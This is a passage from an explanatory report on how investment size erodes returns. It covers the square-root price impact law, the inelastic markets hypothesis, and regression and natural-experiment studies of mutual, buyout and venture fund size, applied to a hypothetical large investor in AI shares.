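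Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that this argument gives the typical size of a fluctuation, while the law describes an average move in the direction of the trade. They argue that getting from one to the other would require market participants to work out which anonymous trades belong to the same investor. As a test, they reason that if Bonart's account depends on a steady stream of trading, a single order placed long after the investor's previous one shouldn't follow the square-root law. Their fund's data seem to show that such orders do follow it, though they are re-examining this. The simulations in *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) suggest that the law holds only if traders both split their orders and see new offers replace the old ones.

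If price impact is mechanical, a sovereign fund investing in AI without special knowledge pays as much to buy as a specialist does, but if Bonart is right about informed trading, the specialist's cost rises faster with order size than the fund's.

### How large a position pays

Suppose an investor buys $10 billion of shares in a hypothetical AI company that trades $2 billion a day with a daily volatility of 5%. If *Y* is 0.7, the purchase raises the price by 0.7 × 5% × √(10/2), or 7.8%. During the purchase, the price rises with the square root of the amount bought so far, so the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final move, or 5.2%. On $10 billion, that is about $520 million.

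Now suppose the investor expects the shares to beat the benchmark by *α*, measured from the price before the buying began. Ignoring the cost of selling,

profit = *αQ* − ⅔*Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*) × *Q*

Profit is largest where one more dollar of shares adds nothing, which happens when *α* = *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*). Solving for the size of the position gives

*Q** = *V*(*α*/*Yσ*)²

The investor should keep buying until the price has risen by the full expected gain. For a gain of 10%, *Q** is about $16 billion. The average extra cost at that size is 6.7%, so the investor keeps 3.3%, or $544 million. If selling later costs as much as buying, the costs double and the best position is a quarter as large, about $4 billion.

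| Position | Final price move | Average cost of buying | Profit, ignoring the cost of selling | Profit if selling costs as much as buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 1.4% | 0.9% | $27 million | $25 million |
| $2 billion | 3.5% | 2.3% | $153 million | $107 million |
| $4.1 billion | 5.0% | 3.3% | $272 million | $136 million |
| $10 billion | 7.8% | 5.2% | $478 million | −$43 million |
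| $16.3 billion | 10.0% | 6.7% | $544 million | −$544 million |
| $30 billion | 13.6% | 9.0% | $289 million | −$2.4 billion |

The investor with $300 million keeps about nine-tenths of the expected gain, not counting the cost of selling. At $10 billion, the percentage return falls by almost half, but the dollar profit is many times larger. An investor of that size who also had to sell in the market would lose money.

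These results depend heavily on the inputs. With the Tokyo average of 0.84 for *Y*, the best position without selling costs drops from $16 billion to $11 billion, while Vasaikar's corrected figure of 0.34 raises it to $69 billion. The expected gain also has a large effect, since an investor who correctly expects 30% instead of 10% can buy nine times as much. An investor who expects an AI company to triple in value has little reason to worry about a 5% entry cost, but forecasts made with that much confidence are often wrong.

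Dividing a company's market value by 200, Bouchaud's ratio, gives a rough estimate of its daily trading volume. Nvidia, worth more than $5 trillion, would trade about $25 billion a day, and an AI company worth $50 billion would trade about $250 million. The table below uses his typical volatility of 2.5% for Nvidia and assumes 5% for the smaller company. These are estimates from general ratios, and both companies' actual volume and volatility change from month to month.

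| | Nvidia | AI company worth $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated daily volume | $25 billion | $250 million |
| Assumed daily volatility | 2.5% | 5% |
| Price move from a $1 billion purchase | 0.35% | 7% |
| Best position for a 10% gain, ignoring the cost of selling | $816 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Best position if selling costs as much as buying | $204 billion | $510 million |

The same $1 billion moves the smaller company's price 20 times as far. The smallest useful position for the investor with $300 billion was $1.5 billion. Once the cost of selling is included, that investor's best position in the smaller company is only a third of that. On these assumptions, the smallest company worth investing in is valued at about $150 billion, instead of the $30 billion that the ownership limit alone would allow.

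The Nvidia result is suspect because $816 billion would buy about 16% of the company, and nobody has data on a purchase like that.

### Beyond the sizes that researchers have measured

Researchers have good evidence on the price impact of orders up to about 10% of a day's volume. The $10 billion purchase in the hypothetical example is five days' volume, or 50 times that size, and the $16 billion one is about 80 times. An investor could stay within 10% of each day's volume by buying $200 million a day, but the $10 billion purchase would then take 50 trading days. Over that time, a share with a daily volatility of 5% typically moves about 35% for other reasons, so an impact of 8% would be very hard to detect in any single case. Researchers need thousands of similar orders to measure the average impact, and there haven't been that many $10 billion purchases.

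It isn't clear how much trading slowly reduces price impact. In the square-root formula, impact depends on an order's total size but not on how long it takes, so spreading the order over more time doesn't help. Bonart calculates that an investor who takes 2% of the trading volume every day for a quarter would move the price by about one day's volatility. *Market Impact* (2018) describes the effect of duration as still controversial, and most of the data on it come from orders that took a day or less.

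Bouchaud expects a different pattern over longer periods. He argues that investors gradually adjust their idea of a fair price to the market price, over a "memory time" of somewhere between a few days and a few weeks. Most of the impact fades, while the rest becomes permanent and grows in a straight line with the size of the order:

permanent impact = ½*σQ*/(*V*√*T*)

where *T* is the memory time in days. With *T* at 20 days, the $10 billion purchase leaves the price about 3% higher. With *T* at five days, it leaves it nearly 6% higher. Because a straight line eventually overtakes a square root, the permanent part alone would exceed the 20-day square-root estimate for purchases above roughly $78 billion. If Bouchaud is right, the square-root law understates the cost of the very largest positions.

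A large fund that is still buying can also look more successful than it is, because its purchases raise the price of the shares it already holds. When the investor in the example finishes buying, its shares trade about 2.5% above their average cost, which gives it a paper gain of $250 million. Early research suggested that the price then falls back to about two-thirds of its peak rise, close to the average price the buyer paid. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, report that later work, which followed prices for several days, found a further decline and perhaps only a small permanent effect. If the impact fades completely and nothing else changes, the investor has a loss of about 5%.

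An investor can also avoid the open market through a block trade, in which a whole stake is sold at one negotiated price. The buyer usually wants a discount for taking on the problem of holding or reselling the shares. In the example, a seller with $10 billion of shares should accept a discount of up to about 5%, since selling gradually would cost that much. A block sale is faster and makes the cost certain, but it requires a buyer who has $10 billion and wants the shares.

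### When money flows into the whole market

Large flows of money can raise the price of the whole stock market as well as a single company's shares. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimates that every $1 invested in the US stock market raises its total value by about $5. Gabaix and Koijen call this the inelastic markets hypothesis because it implies that investors sell few shares when prices rise.

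The explanation lies in the restrictions on fund managers, as summarised in *Discussion of In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Vayanos, 2020). Suppose one fund owns the entire stock market, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds, and its rules require it to keep 80% in shares. A client moves $1.25 of bonds into the fund, which tries to spend $1 of that on shares, but nobody else has any to sell. The fund now holds $21.25 of bonds, so it meets the 80% rule only when its shares are worth $85. The attempt to buy $1 of shares has raised their value by $5.

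To measure the effect, Gabaix and Koijen used quarterly US data on the shareholdings of broad groups such as households, mutual funds, pension funds and foreign investors. Good news increases both purchases and prices, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. They therefore estimated the part of each group's buying that general economic conditions and movements shared with other groups couldn't explain. An unexplained change in a very large group's demand is big enough to move the whole market, so they weighted these changes by group size and used them to estimate how prices respond to demand alone. Economists call the weighted changes granular instrumental variables.

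Hahn, He and colleagues (2026) criticize this method in *Granular Instrumental Variables*. They report that Gabaix and Koijen's estimates range from 4.73 to 5.85, while standard models of asset prices imply 0.05 to 0.1. One criticism is that the original procedure needs many investor groups to separate shared from unshared changes, but the data contain only twelve. They also show that a related method in Gabaix and Koijen's later work can fail to identify the effect when nobody knows how strongly each group responds to shared shocks.

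With their own procedure and the same twelve groups, Hahn and colleagues get 5.05 for 1993 to 2018, and 4.46 when they extend the data to 1988 to 2025. But a statistical test rejects the assumptions behind both figures, probably because the groups don't all respond to prices in the same way. When they keep only the six largest groups, which hold more than 97% of the shares, the test no longer rejects them and the estimates rise to 8.70 and 9.42. The original procedure gives negative estimates, which make no economic sense, for those six groups. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023), which also allows investors to differ, finds an even less responsive market, equivalent to a rise of about $20 for each $1.

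These re-estimates support the claim that flows matter much more than standard theory predicts, but they don't support any exact number, since reasonable changes to the method move the estimate from about 4 to 20. They also all draw on the same few groups of investors.

If each dollar moved from bonds into US shares raised the market's value by $5, moving $300 billion would add $1.5 trillion, or about 2% of the S&P 500's roughly $68 trillion value. If each dollar raised it by $9, the increase would be about 4%.

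Moving money into AI shares from other shares leaves the total invested in the stock market unchanged. Each $1 moved affects a single company's value less than $1 of new money affects the whole market's, because investors swap one company for another more readily than they leave shares altogether. Hahn and colleagues cite estimates that each $1 moved into a company's shares adds between $0.30 and $1.20 to its market value, and Bouchaud's formula for permanent impact gives about $1. If each $1 added $1, moving $300 billion would raise the value of the AI companies in the S&P 500 by about 0.9%. The true effect is probably larger, because these companies make up about half of the index and investors have fewer substitutes for the whole group than for any one of them.

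Gabaix and Koijen estimate the effect over months. Bouchaud suspects that it is much smaller after more than five years, as prices slowly return towards what companies are worth, but he expects this to be very hard to measure. If he is right, investors who buy AI shares while large sums are flowing in pay higher prices and later lose part of what they paid, even if the companies do as well as expected.

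## Statistical comparisons of small and large funds

Price impact is only one cost of size. A large fund may also run out of good ideas, or it may make up for higher trading costs with better research and access. The returns that funds actually earn include all of these effects, so researchers also compare the returns of small and large funds directly. Most use a regression, a calculation that finds the line that best fits the data. The simplest version for mutual funds is

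alpha this month = *a* + *β* × (fund size at the end of last month) + chance

A negative *β* means that larger funds tend to do worse. Researchers use the earlier size because a good month makes a fund larger. If they used the size at the end of the same month, large funds would look successful simply because they had just grown.

### Separating size from skill

The main flaw in this design is that skilled managers attract money. Suppose alpha falls by 0.3 percentage points for every $1 billion in a fund. A skilled manager who would earn 6% on the first dollar runs $10 billion and earns 3%. A weaker manager who would earn 2% on the first dollar runs $1 billion and earns 1.7%. The larger fund does better, even though both managers would earn a higher percentage return on less money.

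Fund fixed effects deal with this problem by giving each fund its own average return, so the regression compares a fund only with itself at other times. This removes differences in skill between managers, provided that each manager's skill stays the same. A link between size and return can appear within a fund even if Berk and Green are right that investors can't use size to predict returns. Investors sometimes overestimate a manager's ability and send too much money, and the fund then does badly. Researchers can see this mistake in the fund's full record, which investors didn't have when they made it.

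Comparing a fund with itself over time can also make size seem to reduce returns when it has no effect. Suppose a fund has a lucky year. It grows because its investments gain value and clients add money. The next year is, on average, an ordinary one. The record then shows a high return when the fund was small and a lower return when it was larger, as if growth had caused the decline. The error is worst for funds with short records.

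Pástor and colleagues correct this bias with a method called recursive demeaning. An ordinary fixed-effects regression compares a fund's size with its average over the whole record, which includes later growth that came from luck. Recursive demeaning compares the fund's size only with its own past sizes, then uses the result to predict how its next return will compare with its average return over the rest of the record. Past sizes don't reflect later luck, so that luck can't create a false link between size and returns.

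The methods were tested on 300 funds simulated over 100 months, with returns set so that size had no effect on them. The simple regression almost always showed larger funds doing better, and the fixed-effects regression almost always showed funds doing worse as they grew. Recursive demeaning showed an effect in only 6% of the simulations, about the rate expected by chance. But it makes real effects harder to detect. When the simulated funds lost 0.3 percentage points a month for every extra $100 million, a very large penalty, it detected the effect only about a fifth of the time.

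### Mutual funds

The best-known early study, *Does Fund Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* (Chen, Hong, Huang and Kubik, 2004), used US data from 1963 to 1999. It found that larger funds did worse, but mainly among funds that buy shares in small companies, which fits the evidence on price impact. The study compared different funds with one another and could not observe managers' skill. If better managers ran the larger funds, it understated how much size reduces returns.

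The data behind the 2004 estimate had more serious problems. Adams, Hayunga and Mansi (2018), in *Diseconomies of Scale in the Actively-Managed Mutual Fund Industry*, reran the original calculations and traced the result to fewer than 2% of the observations. They checked the 20 most influential funds against outside sources and found that most of the extreme values were bad data. About a quarter of the data set fell outside the intended sample of diversified US stock funds, such as data on precious-metals and international funds. Once they removed the errors, the effect of size became small and statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. They got the same result with data up to 2014. This is a good reason to stop relying on the 2004 estimate, but it doesn't show that size is harmless, because rerunning the same design still doesn't separate the effect of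 size from that of skill.

Pástor and colleagues studied 3,126 US funds from 1979 to 2011, checking two databases against each other. Using recursive demeaning, they estimated that an extra $1 billion lowered a fund's return by about 0.25 percentage points a year. The estimate was statistically insignificant and so imprecise that their figures are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.1 points a year to a gain of about 0.6 points. They describe the evidence on individual funds as inconclusive, which is a fairer reading than "no effect".

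The study found much clearer evidence that funds do worse as the whole industry grows. For each additional percentage point of the US stock market that active funds owned, the average fund's alpha fell by almost 0.4 percentage points a year in the main sample, which starts in 1993, and by about 0.2 points over the full period. The industry's share rose from 2.4% of the market in 1979 to 16.8% at the end of 2011. Alpha fell more at funds that traded heavily or had volatile returns.

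The fund industry's growth could explain why funds' returns didn't improve even though their managers apparently became more skilled. Pástor and colleagues estimate that average skill, measured as the alpha a fund would earn on its first dollar if there were no other funds, rose from 0.24% to 0.42% a month. New funds seem to have been more skilled than existing ones, since funds up to three years old beat those over ten years old by about 0.9 percentage points a year before fees. A typical fund's returns declined as it aged, but the decline disappeared once the researchers accounted for the industry's growth.

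If crowding lowers returns because funds compete for the same bargains, a fund should suffer most when similar funds grow. Pástor and colleagues divided the industry by investment style, such as small growth companies or large value companies, and found no sign of this. They suspect that their categories measured competition badly, which is plausible because funds in different categories often buy the same shares. They also don't claim that industry growth caused the lower returns. Both points matter for AI, where the worry is that too much money is going into one theme. The evidence is about active funds as a whole and is weaker for crowding within one part of the market.

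Harvey and Liu (2021), in *Decreasing Returns to Scale, Fund Flows, and Performance*, do find that a fund's own size lowers its alpha, by about 0.2 percentage points a year when the average fund doubles relative to the industry. They measure growth in percentages instead of dollars, because another $100 million is a much larger change for a $50 million fund than for a $10 billion one. They also let each fund have its own sensitivity to size and give less weight to funds with short records, where the error from past luck is largest.

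The two studies' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. For a fund that grows from $1 billion to $2 billion, Pástor and colleagues estimate a loss of 0.25 points a year, which is not statistically significant, while Harvey and Liu estimate a significant loss of 0.2 points. The main difference is that Harvey and Liu estimate the average effect more precisely. Other researchers using newer methods have also found that a fund's size reduces its returns. Adams and colleagues report that Zhu, for example, found this after re-examining the Pástor study with a modified version of recursive demeaning. On balance, the mutual fund evidence now suggests that a fund's own size has a real but modest effect, at least in the United States. Pástor and colleagues cite a study of 27 countries in which funds outside the US seemed to do better as they grew.

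Harvey and Liu also found that investors put the most money into funds whose returns seem least sensitive to size, and that they put in too much. Those funds later perform worse than funds whose returns seem more sensitive to size. An AI fund known for handling large sums well could run into the same problem.

For hedge funds, Pástor and colleagues cite *Hedge Funds: Performance, Risk, and Capital Formation* (Fung, Hsieh, Naik and Ramadorai, 2008) as evidence of decreasing returns. The study uses data from 1995 to 2004 on funds that invest in other hedge funds. Those that produced alpha attracted more money, which made it harder for them to keep producing it. Borrowing can also make a hedge fund larger in the market than its clients' money suggests. If a fund has $10 billion from clients and borrows another $10 billion to buy shares, its trades move prices as much as those of a $20 billion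 fund.

### Past luck in buyout and venture funds

Buyout funds use investors' money and loans to buy control of companies, while venture funds take smaller stakes. A firm that runs such funds raises a new one every few years and can't add money to a fund once it has closed, so researchers compare successive funds from the same firm.

Kaplan and Schoar (2005), in *Private Equity Performance*, found that larger funds did better across firms, but that when a given firm raised a larger fund, its returns fell. One would expect this pattern if skill and size were correlated. A later summary by Kaplan and Lerner put the decline at 1.5 to 2 percentage points of annual return for a 50% increase in fund size. Many investors have drawn the same lesson from experience, and some avoid firms whose funds double or triple in size.

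*Decreasing Returns or Reversion to the Mean* (Rossi, 2018) finds the same decline in a sample of 1,333 buyout and 1,177 venture funds but argues that most of it reflects good luck in earlier funds that did not repeat. Investors give more money to firms whose last fund did well. Rossi divided buyout firms that raised a second fund into three groups by how much fund size grew from the first to the second. In the fastest-growing group, the second fund was on average 3.5 times the size of the first, and the first had returned 24.5% a year. In the slowest-growing group, the second fund was about the same size as the first, and the first had returned 15.2% a year.

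Rossi attributes only about 7% of the variation in private fund returns to lasting differences in skill. On that estimate, skill accounts for 0.7 points of the 9.3-point gap between the two groups, and luck accounts for the other 8.6. There is no reason to expect the next fund to repeat that luck, so returns at the firms that grew fastest would be expected to fall the most, even if growth did no harm.

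Rossi simulated 10,000 sets of funds to measure how much of the decline luck could explain. The simulated firms had the same mix of skill and luck as real ones, and money followed good returns in the same way, but size had no effect on returns. An ordinary fixed-effects regression still found a large penalty for growth in every simulation, averaging about 80% of the penalty in the real data. Most of this false effect came from lucky firms raising bigger funds, and little came from the frequent failure of unlucky firms to raise another fund.

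Before the correction, doubling a fund's size appears to reduce annual returns by about 4.0 percentage points for buyout funds and 5.9 points for venture funds. After it, the estimated reductions are 0.7 and 1.0 points, and neither is statistically significant. Rossi adds that the test would have detected an effect a quarter as large as the uncorrected one. This is too optimistic, because an effect of that size is only just large enough to count as significant, and chance would push the estimate below that threshold about half the time. The correction shows convincingly that the old estimates were much too high, but a reduction of one or two points per doubling remains possible.

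Rossi's result also applies only to the fund sizes that firms have chosen so far. Many successful venture firms turn money away even though their fees rise with assets, which suggests that they expect a larger fund to do worse. Size may therefore look harmless in the data because managers stop raising money before size hurts returns. A new investor that put $100 billion into venture funds could push them beyond that point, so it could not rely on Rossi's result.

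The correction concerns only a firm's own growth. Rossi cites earlier work by Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan showing that private funds raised in years of heavy fundraising do significantly worse than others. Possible causes include more competition for deals, the entry of less skilled firms and easy credit. As with mutual funds, the evidence of harm is therefore stronger for the total amount of money than for the size of any one fund.

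### Averages and medians

The largest study of private funds is less clear about the effect of total money. *Scale, Scope, and Speed in Private Capital Funds* (Brown, Fermand and colleagues, 2024) examined 10,276 buyout, venture, credit, property and infrastructure funds with $8.7 trillion of committed capital. It analysed the performance of those that started between 1994 and 2018.

They measured performance by the public market equivalent (PME), a ratio that Kaplan and Schoar developed. It compares what a fund's investors received with what they would have received by putting the same money into a market index on the same dates. A PME of 1.2 means investors ended up with 20% more than the index would have given them.

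Brown and colleagues found no downward trend in performance for any type of fund, although the assets of North American private funds grew about fifty-fold between 1994 and 2022. Public markets also grew, so private funds grew only about sixfold relative to them and still made up less than 3% of the combined total. The absence of a trend is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if private funds became a much larger part of the market. Buyout and credit funds tended to perform worse in the year after they grew relative to public markets, but the study found no such pattern for venture funds.

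They also found that a fund's performance was unrelated to its growth over the previous fund, which agrees with Rossi's corrected estimates. Fund size did matter, but how much depends on whether one looks at the average or the typical fund.

| Funds by size | Average PME | Median PME |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 1.53 | 1.17 |
| Second quarter | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| Third quarter | 1.34 | 1.14 |
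| Largest quarter | 1.29 | 1.18 |

A typical large fund did about as well as a typical small one. The smallest funds had a higher average return because a few of them did extremely well. Large funds find that hard to match, since one successful company makes less difference to a large fund. Returns also varied much less among large funds.

Brown and colleagues conclude that fund size hasn't been a major factor in returns. That conclusion is reasonable for someone choosing a single fund, who is unlikely to pick one of the rare spectacular ones. But an investor who spreads money across hundreds of small funds should expect something close to their average return, and the smallest funds did much better on average. Although a few funds caused this difference, it still matters because venture investors rely on a few large successes.

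An investor with $300 million could build such a portfolio, but one with $300 billion would struggle. More than 80% of the funds in the study were smaller than $1 billion, and together they held only about 30% of the capital. These smaller funds raised roughly $2.6 trillion over more than 25 years, or about $100 billion a year. An investor who took a tenth of each fund would place around $10 billion a year and need 30 years to invest $300 billion. Fundraising has grown, so this would be faster today, but the investor would also need a staff able to assess thousands of funds.

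### Profit in dollars

The studies above measure percentage returns. Braun, Dorau and colleagues (2026), in *Size, Returns, and Value*, also measure the dollar value that private equity firms create. Their data cover the cash flows into and out of 12,910 deals by 940 buyout funds. They calculate each deal's net present value using a discount rate equal to the return on the regional stock market plus two percentage points a year. About 44% of the deals did not beat that rate, so their net present value was zero or negative.

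| Fund in the firm's sequence | Average size | Average PME before fees | Average net present value | Net present value per dollar of fund size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $372 million | 2.21 | $238 million | 64 cents |
| Second | $530 million | 1.91 | $185 million | 35 cents |
| Third | $839 million | 1.82 | $377 million | 45 cents |
| Fourth | $1.3 billion | 1.67 | $512 million | 39 cents |
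| Fifth and later | $2.3 billion | 1.62 | $544 million | 24 cents |

All dollar figures are in 2000 prices. Firms' later funds were about six times as large as their first ones and created a little more than twice as much value. The percentage return fell while the dollar profit rose, as the theory of decreasing returns predicts for a fund below its best size. But funds in the bottom row were almost $1 billion larger than fourth funds and created only $32 million more value, or about 3 cents for each extra dollar.

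Unsuccessful firms drop out along the way, so the rows don't follow the same group of firms. A firm whose first fund did badly is included in the top row but may never have raised a fifth fund. The firms in the bottom row were probably better than average to begin with, so the table may understate how much growth reduces returns.

Dollar profit doesn't always rise with fund size. Funds that started between 2005 and 2010 were about twice as large on average as those from the previous five years, but their average net present value was lower, at $330 million compared with $468 million. Many of the later funds invested just before the 2008 financial crisis, so size may not have been the cause.

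Private equity firms have good reason to grow anyway. Their management fee fell only from 2.00% for first funds to 1.74% for fifth and later ones, so at the average sizes in the table, annual fees rose from about $7 million to $39 million. Investors also received more in total from later funds, about $347 million of net present value compared with $154 million, but less per dollar of fund size, 15 cents compared with 41 cents. An investor with little money would prefer the first funds, whereas one with a great deal might accept the later ones because it can't get enough into small funds.

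The larger funds mostly made larger deals. The average number of deals rose only from 14.5 to 18.8, while the average investment per deal quadrupled. A partner can oversee only a limited number of companies, and Braun and colleagues cite earlier research showing that private equity firms earn less when they hold more investments at once. Braun and colleagues also estimated how returns changed with deal size for each of 412 managers with at least five completed deals. Returns fell with size for 74% of them, compared with 82% of mutual funds in the earlier study by Barras and colleagues. For the average manager, doubling the size of a deal lowered its PME by 0.30.

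Rossi's objection could apply here too. Braun and colleagues show that managers with good records go on to lead larger deals. If some of those records were lucky, returns would fall on the larger deals even if size did no harm. With only a handful of deals per manager, it is hard to tell whether lower returns come from deal size or from earlier luck running out.

They also report that success has become more persistent in dollars and less persistent in percentages. Among funds that closed from 1996 on, a high PME in one fund is a weak predictor of the PME of the next, but a high net present value still predicts another. They interpret this as managers using their skill to run more money. Some of the persistence in dollars may instead come from fund size, because a firm with a large fund usually raises another large one. If both funds return even slightly more than the discount rate, both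 will make large dollar profits.

The way firms divide their money is more convincing evidence of skill. Managers with better records received about 20% more capital for their next deal than their colleagues, and Braun and colleagues associate around 40% of the value created with such decisions. A very large investor in AI could copy this by giving more money to the teams that have earned the most dollars, but it would need several years of results to identify them.

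### The estimates in common units

The table below expresses the main estimates as the fall in annual return when a fund doubles in size. Where a study reports only PME, the table uses Kaplan and Lerner's conversion, in which a fall of 0.07 in PME corresponds to a fall of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in annual return. These conversions are rough because the relation between PME and annual return depends on how long a fund holds its investments.

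| Study | Funds | Fall in annual return from doubling | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pástor and colleagues | US mutual funds, from $1 billion to $2 billion | 0.25 points | No |
| Harvey and Liu | Mutual funds of any size | 0.2 points | Yes |
| Kaplan and Schoar | Private funds, past luck included | 2.6 to 3.4 points | Yes |
| Rossi | Buyout funds, past luck included | 4.0 points | Yes |
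| Rossi | Buyout funds, past luck removed | 0.7 points | No |
| Rossi | Venture funds, past luck included | 5.9 points | Yes |
| Rossi | Venture funds, past luck removed | 1.0 points | No |
| Brown and colleagues | All private funds, from $1 billion to $2 billion | 0.5 to 1 point | Yes |
| Braun and colleagues | Buyout funds | 1.2 to 1.6 points | Yes |

The estimates that don't remove past luck from a firm's own record are the highest. The rest range from 0.2 points for mutual funds to about 1.5 points for private ones. It makes sense that the effect would be larger for private funds, because they can't put surplus money into an index and have fewer companies to choose from. But Brown et al. and Braun et al. compare different firms in these estimates, so differences in skill could make their figures too high or too low.

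Even a small reduction in annual return with each doubling of fund size can add up. An investor with $300 billion has a thousand times as much as one with $300 million, which is about ten doublings. If each doubling lowered the annual return by 0.2 percentage points, the larger investor would earn about 2 points a year less. At 0.7 points per doubling, the difference would be about 7 points. Nobody has shown that the reduction per doubling stays the same over such a range.

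### The largest funds in the data

Very few of the funds in these studies come near $100 billion. In Pástor and colleagues' data, the median fund had $265 million and 99% of the observations were below $24.4 billion. When they dropped the largest 1%, the estimated negative effect of size on returns grew but was still statistically insignificant. Only about 1% of the private funds that Brown and colleagues studied exceeded $9 billion. Braun and colleagues' buyout funds averaged $931 million in 2000 dollars.

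For very large funds, the estimated effect of size on returns depends more on the choice of formula than on the data. Harvey and Liu assume that each doubling in size lowers a fund's annual return by the same amount, so a fund that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion would lose about 1.3 percentage points a year. Pástor and colleagues assume in their main formula that each extra dollar lowers the return by the same amount. Extended to $100 billion, that formula implies a loss of about 25 points a year, which is hard to believe for a fund that can buy the largest listed companies. The two formulas give nearly the same answer at $1 billion, where there is plenty of data.

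For listed shares, the gap is smaller than it looks in dollars. Pástor and colleagues adjust fund sizes for the growth of the stock market, because a fund's effect on prices depends on how much of the market it owns. The S&P 500 was worth roughly $11 trillion at the end of 2011 and, on the earlier estimate, is worth about $68 trillion now. A fund with the same share of the market as the study's $24.4 billion fund would therefore have about $150 billion today, or about $70 billion if it bought only the 41 AI companies on Bianco's list. A $300 billion fund limited to those companies would own about four times as large a share of its market as the $24.4 billion fund, which was larger than 99% of the funds in the study.

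## Natural experiments that changed a fund's size

Even careful statistics can't fully separate the effect of a fund's size from that of its manager's skill. Ideally, a researcher would give extra money to randomly chosen funds and compare their later returns with those of other funds. Nobody is likely to pay for that, but outside events sometimes change a fund's size for reasons unrelated to its manager's skill. Economists call these events natural experiments.

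If an event makes some funds 5% larger than similar funds that it didn't affect, and the larger funds then earn 0.1 percentage points less a year, dividing 0.1 by 5 shows that each 1% of extra size lowers annual returns by 0.02 points. This works only if the event changes fund size by enough to measure and doesn't affect returns in any other way, for example by bringing in a new manager.

### Star ratings

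The research company Morningstar gives mutual funds one to five stars based on their past risk-adjusted returns. Within each category of fund, the top 10% get five stars and the next 22.5% get four. A fund at the 90th percentile therefore gets one more star than a fund at the 89th, although their managers are probably about equally good. Many investors pay attention to the stars, so the five-star fund attracts more money.

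Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, used this jump as a natural experiment. Over the next 24 months, five-star funds received about 6% more new money than four-star funds with nearly the same record. The extra size had a negligible effect on their returns.

Reuter and Zitzewitz's 2015 draft of the same paper covers almost every US mutual fund between December 1996 and August 2009, with 491,863 monthly observations. They compared actively managed funds within five percentiles of a star-rating threshold, in the same category and month. Funds just above the three-to-four-star and four-to-five-star thresholds received 0.6% more money in the first month and 2.9% more over two years. Over those two years, stock funds grew by an extra 2.3%, and their total return was 0.07 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily have produced.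 Funds that buy medium-sized companies or municipal bonds did slightly better after the extra inflows.

The comparison would be misleading if skilled managers could make their funds finish just above a rating threshold. Reuter and Zitzewitz found no unusual cluster of funds just above the thresholds, and the same funds didn't repeatedly finish there. Funds on the two sides also had similar inflows before the new ratings could affect them. These checks make it hard to attribute the result to hidden differences in skill.

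The data don't justify calling the cost of size "negligible" for someone deciding how much to invest. Reuter and Zitzewitz mainly wanted to know whether this cost could explain why good performance rarely lasts, as Berk and Green had argued. In their data, a fund that beat its peers by one point in one year beat them by about 0.09 points in the next. Berk and Green's figures imply 0.42 points if size did no harm. For size to explain that gap, each 1% increase in size would have to lower the annual return by about 0.35 points, which is roughly 24 points for a doubling. The results easily rule out a cost that high, but a much smaller one would still matter to an investor.

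The draft's 12-month results imply, with 95% confidence, that a 1% increase in fund size changes the annual return by between −0.05 and +0.08 points. Doubling a fund takes about 70 steps of 1%, so if each step has the same effect, the range for a doubling is roughly −4 to +6 points. Harvey and Liu's estimate from ordinary fund data, a loss of 0.2 points per doubling, is well inside that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

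The design also fails for funds that buy small companies, where price impact should be greatest. Crossing a threshold didn't bring these funds more money over a year or longer, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect of a change in size.

Sector funds, which invest in a single industry, are the closest match to an AI fund. An extra star had an unusually large effect on their size, making them 13.7% larger after two years. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that each 1% of extra size lowered these funds' returns by 0.02 points over the first year, as if they had paid about 2% too much for the shares they bought with the new money. But the range runs from a loss of 0.14 points to a gain of 0.10, so it doesn't rule out a much larger loss. When Reuter and Zitzewitz repeated the analysis with other ways of grouping funds, five of the 16 estimates for sector funds showed a statistically significant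 loss and one showed a significant gain.

### Fund mergers

When one mutual fund acquires another, it takes over all of that fund's assets at once, without having to attract new clients. McLemore (2019), in *Do Mutual Funds Have Decreasing Returns to Scale?*, found that acquiring funds performed worse after the merger, and that the decline was likely to be larger when the merger enlarged the fund more. The liquidity of the fund's holdings (how easily it could trade them) was an important factor, which fits the evidence on price impact.

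Such mergers are common. *When Funds Merge* (Lopez Rago, 2026), a paper from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, counts 1,846 between 2011 and 2023, excluding funds that acquired more than one other fund. About 65% of the mergers counted joined two funds run by the same company.

The weak point in this evidence is that the company chooses the acquiring fund. It may prefer a fund that has recently done well, perhaps partly through luck that won't be repeated. The enlarged fund may also have to pay to sell unwanted shares. McLemore found that neither earlier good performance nor the cost of combining the funds explained the decline, but the company could still have had other reasons for its choice that researchers can't see. For this reason, Lopez Rago, who studied how mergers affect fees, describes his results as associations and not as proof of cause.

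McLemore also found that when investors took money out of the acquiring funds that did badly, the funds shrank and their performance tended to recover. The recovery fits the theory that size had hurt returns, but it is weaker evidence than the original decline. Investors left because returns were poor, and some funds would have recovered from a run of bad luck even if they had stayed large.

Mergers of whole investment firms can have the opposite effect. Luo, Manconi and Schumacher, in *Returns to Scale from Labor Specialization*, found that a larger firm could give its fund managers more specialised work, which added an average of $54 million of value per deal per year. Most of the gain came from mergers that made the firm much larger. This is compatible with McLemore's result because a firm can grow by running more funds without making each one bigger. A very large AI investor could also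 gain by employing separate specialists in chips, software and power, even if each could only invest a limited sum well.

### A scandal that shrank rival funds

Star ratings and mergers change the size of the fund itself. In *Competitor Scale and Mutual Fund Behavior*, Jakab (2018) tested whether money in competing funds also lowers a fund's return, using an event that changed the size of those competitors. In September 2003, New York's attorney general announced investigations into fund companies that had let favoured clients trade fund units at out-of-date prices. By October 2004 the scandal involved 25 companies, which had managed more than a fifth of the industry's assets, and investors were withdrawing their money.

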